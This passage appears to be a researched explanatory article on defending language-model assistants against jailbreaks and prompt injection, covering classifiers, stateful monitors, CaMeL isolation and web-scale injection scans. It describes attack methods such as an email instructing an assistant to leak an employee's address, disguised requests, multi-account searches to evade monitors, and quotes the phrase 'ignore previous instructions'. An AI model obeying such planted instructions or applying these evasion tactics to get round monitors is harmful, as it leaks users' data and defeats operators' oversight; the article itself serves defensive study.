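Google uses a similar mixture to protect Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules about which tools the model may use in sequence, classifiers that Google retrains on artificial variants of new attacks, and further defences built on language models. For an urgent threat, staff can add a pattern that blocks particular text, which is signature detection. Gavish says training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no figures. Microsoft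 has found that marking the untrusted parts of a prompt as data makes injections harder, according to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

None of these layers is clearly an anomaly detector. Google's classifiers learn from examples of attacks. OpenAI's monitoring may include an anomaly detector, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it works. The closest thing to a baseline is David C's advice that operators should know what normal operation looks like and log enough to notice departures from it, such as a run of failed tool calls. This baseline describes what the agent does, which an attacker may find harder to disguise than the wording of a document. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an injection in endless ways.

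OpenAI considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, Gavish says it is not something you "solve" and move on from, and David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent it completely. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also says that filters which sort inputs into malicious and ordinary don't usually catch fully developed attacks, and compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

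OpenAI's example is a friendly email about a company restructuring. Among ordinary requests to finalise job descriptions and check budgets, it includes an instruction for the reader's AI assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside website. The email worked 50% of the time when tested with one particular user request. It resembles the office notes that evaded the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI publishes no detection rates to support its general claim about filters, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate their weakness.

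### A classifier trained on written rules

Anthropic has published much more detail about its defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The defence starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about what the company's model, Claude, may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain banned chemicals. Anthropic trains classifiers on artificial conversations that it generates from these rules.

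Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the current design. A linear probe reads Claude's hidden states during every conversation, at almost no cost. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the conversation too. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

It refuses to continue if $z$ is above a threshold. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore flagged about one in 110 of the requests it received. The two stages also make fairly different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other.

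The 0.05% includes any real attacks in the traffic, so the false-positive rate should be no higher than that. At that rate, ten million harmless requests a day would lead to at most 5,000 refusals, compared with 100,000 for a detector allowed a 1% false-positive rate. The rate can be this low partly because the classifiers target one kind of harm, whereas an anomaly detector flags anything unusual, including harmless requests.

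Anthropic paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. They had to find a single method that would make Claude answer eight forbidden questions. The table counts methods that got Claude to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Methods found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
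| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system did best, with one method found in about 1,736 hours of work and none that answered all eight questions. But if it were only as good as the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would still turn up one method or none about 48% of the time, and at the previous generation's rate they would do so about 12% of the time. The test therefore shows that the final system is hard to beat and much cheaper to run, but it is weak evidence that the system is more robust than the others.

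Attackers who use disguise here also get worse answers from the model. Two methods that got around the previous generation of defenses, by breaking up requests and disguising answers, cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. Anthropic worries about the gap between the two lower scores because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces performance even less.

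Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Experts working outside the bounty programme found ways to make the two-stage system that lacks a probe answer every question, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, report that automated searches can now beat even the strongest classifiers that judge one request at a time, although the attacker learns only whether each request was blocked. Such a search may need thousands of requests, which the operator can look for.

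### Detecting the search for an attack

Suppose that 1 in 100 of an attacker's prompts gets past a detector. The attacker then needs 100 tries on average to get one through, and the detector flags the other 99. If the detector has a 1% false-positive rate, an ordinary user gets about one flag per 100 requests. The attacker's account therefore stands out, even if the prompt that gets through looks normal.

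The operator could suspend any account that collects ten flags within 100 requests. If an ordinary user's flags are independent, the chance of getting ten is about 1 in 13 million. The attacker has to succeed within the first ten tries, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

This method evaluates each request against the history of the account it comes from, much as a bank checks a transaction against a customer's baseline. An attacker who could once have kept trying until something worked now fails about nine times out of ten, although the detector itself is no more accurate.

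Flags on an honest user's questions are not really independent. A novelist writing about a poisoner may ask 100 questions that resemble attacks and collect 30 flags. The operator would need to review such accounts before suspending them, or accept losing some harmless customers.

An attacker can also avoid building up a record by practising on a private copy of the detector, or on a similar one, where the operator can't see the attempts. If half the prompts that pass the copy also pass the real detector, then on average the attacker needs two live tries and is flagged once.

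An attacker can also spread the tries over many accounts. One who abandons each account after nine flags would need about 12 accounts on average, or about $60 if each costs $5. A limit on flags per account therefore deters people who want a free answer but not someone with a serious purpose, unless the operator can make new accounts expensive or recognise that the same person is behind all 12.

### Comparing requests from different accounts

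Operators can try to link the accounts by comparing their requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for many near-copies of requests the system has already refused, since these suggest someone is refining a jailbreak. Researchers call a detector stateful if it remembers earlier requests.

According to Sabolić and colleagues, image researchers compared recent submissions for similarity, for each user separately in 2019 and across all users in 2022. Text is harder because an attacker can reword a request completely, so the detector has to compare meanings. Similarity alone is not suspicious, because honest people also send similar requests. Thousands may ask for help with the same tax form in the week before a deadline.

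Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that deals with both problems:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system computes an embedding of the request and adds it to the group of earlier requests, from any account, that it most resembles.
3. When a group has gathered enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.
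4. If they add up to an attack, the system refuses the request.

Attackers can split a harmful job into parts that look harmless. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers with about thirty targets gave Claude small tasks that looked defensive, such as mapping a system or checking passwords. Anthropic identified the operation only by combining evidence from separate sessions.

When Brown and colleagues spread a simulated attack over several accounts, a standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Their own monitor caught such attacks about 30% sooner and added almost no delay to 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants across accounts. But its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulated traffic contained only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large service probably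 has far more.

Sabolić and colleagues tested their version of this monitor against two automated jailbreak searches. It cut the success rate of one from 77% to 0% and of the other from 80% to 9%. But searches adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time, and an attacker could also make it block more harmless users.

Even without an attack, the monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the detector that judged each request separately. Sabolić and colleagues built the monitor from general-purpose models and gave it no account information. A live system might perform better, because a company could train better models and also use payment details or network addresses. The researchers still consider such monitoring promising because it forces the attacker to do more than repeat a simple search.

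### When the attacker is not the user

Account histories are much less useful against prompt injection, because the person who writes the injection is not the person using the agent. Suppose an attacker emails a fake invoice with hidden instructions to 10,000 people. Each victim's account has an ordinary history when the assistant opens the email. If the detector flags the attack, the flag goes on the victim's record, and suspending that account would only harm the victim. The attacker may not have an account with the company.

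The attacker still has to refine the injection, but can do so on another model or a private copy of the agent. The victims' assistants then receive only the finished version.

A provider that compares what its agents read could notice the same strange invoice in thousands of mailboxes and count the failed agent actions that follow. This would work best against mass mailings. If an attacker writes one email for one finance director, the provider has nothing to compare it with, and a single failed tool call looks like an ordinary software error.

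### Limiting what an agent can do

An operator can also limit the damage from an attack without detecting it. Under a rule that David C passes on from a discussion between two developers, a model that reads something from an outsider should drop to that outsider's privileges. A company would not let a stranger search its customer records, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to search them either.

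CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies this principle more precisely. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date of the school concert in an email and put it in the calendar. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, CaMeL divides the work between two language models:

1. The planning model reads the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, gets the date from it and adds an event to the calendar.
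2. The second model reads the email and returns the date. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each action against the operator's security rules.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it, so that it can run these checks. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step. At worst, the email can supply a wrong date. But if the user had asked the agent to send a document to an address given in the email, an attacker could change the address, and only the security rules would stop the document from going there.

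Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents that pass work to each other. Injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. A weakness remains because one agent may copy text from an email into its instructions to another, which then treats the text as if it came from a user. An extended version keeps outside text separate from user instructions even between agents, and no attack in the test succeeded against it. It made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

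Other tests found a greater loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its security rules on, but that its usefulness collapsed. With the rules off, 138 of 141 injections in one category got through on one model. These injections were probably meant to change data rather than add actions, and separating the two models doesn't prevent changes to data. Two other attacks succeeded because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file contained.

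Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose more, because the planner has to write the whole program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the planner prepare for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for agents that use simpler tools.

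The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. The isolation guarantees that the agents take only steps in the plan, but not that they interpret the screen correctly, so an attacker could still steer them into the wrong branch, for instance by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice.

A 43% drop in an agent's performance is large, but detectors can cause large drops too. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, two detectors nearly halved the share of tasks completed and still let most attacks through.

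Some companies restrict only the most dangerous actions. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether an agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. If so, the system either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says its link protection guards only against data leaking through a web address and doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy.

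### Injections found in web pages and email

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, they confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. A detector that caught all of these pages with a 1% false-positive rate would also flag about 12 million harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,240 would be real.

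Most of these injections were crude. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 in all, including some from two other search services, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Website owners had written about four fifths of the injections found in the main search, and many were meant to keep AI systems from copying the site or to reveal automated visitors. In tests on 13 models, smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

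A search for known phrases can't find an injection that reads like an office memo, so these figures cover only attackers who didn't disguise their wording. More than half the matches in the main search were not injections. Google had the same problem in its own scan, where many matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection.

SecurityWeek reports that Google's scan found pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the malicious attacks increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took template reuse across websites as a sign of organised tools.

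Attackers are already disguising malicious emails as normal ones. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, describe a fake cloud storage warning that contained the text of a real Adidas newsletter in font size zero. A health insurance scam hid a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The hidden text is meant to make the message as a whole look harmless, and it contains no instructions to the mail filter.

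This is the same idea as padding an attack with ordinary network traffic, and it can work against a filter that averages its score over the whole message. A filter that reads only what the recipient can see would ignore the padding.

Bertiger and Wescott say that this kind of disguise is the most common form of prompt injection they see, while the type that makes headlines accounts for less than 1%. These are Sublime's own observations, and the company sells protection against such attacks. Sublime caught both of the messages it describes, so we can't tell from them how many similar ones got through.
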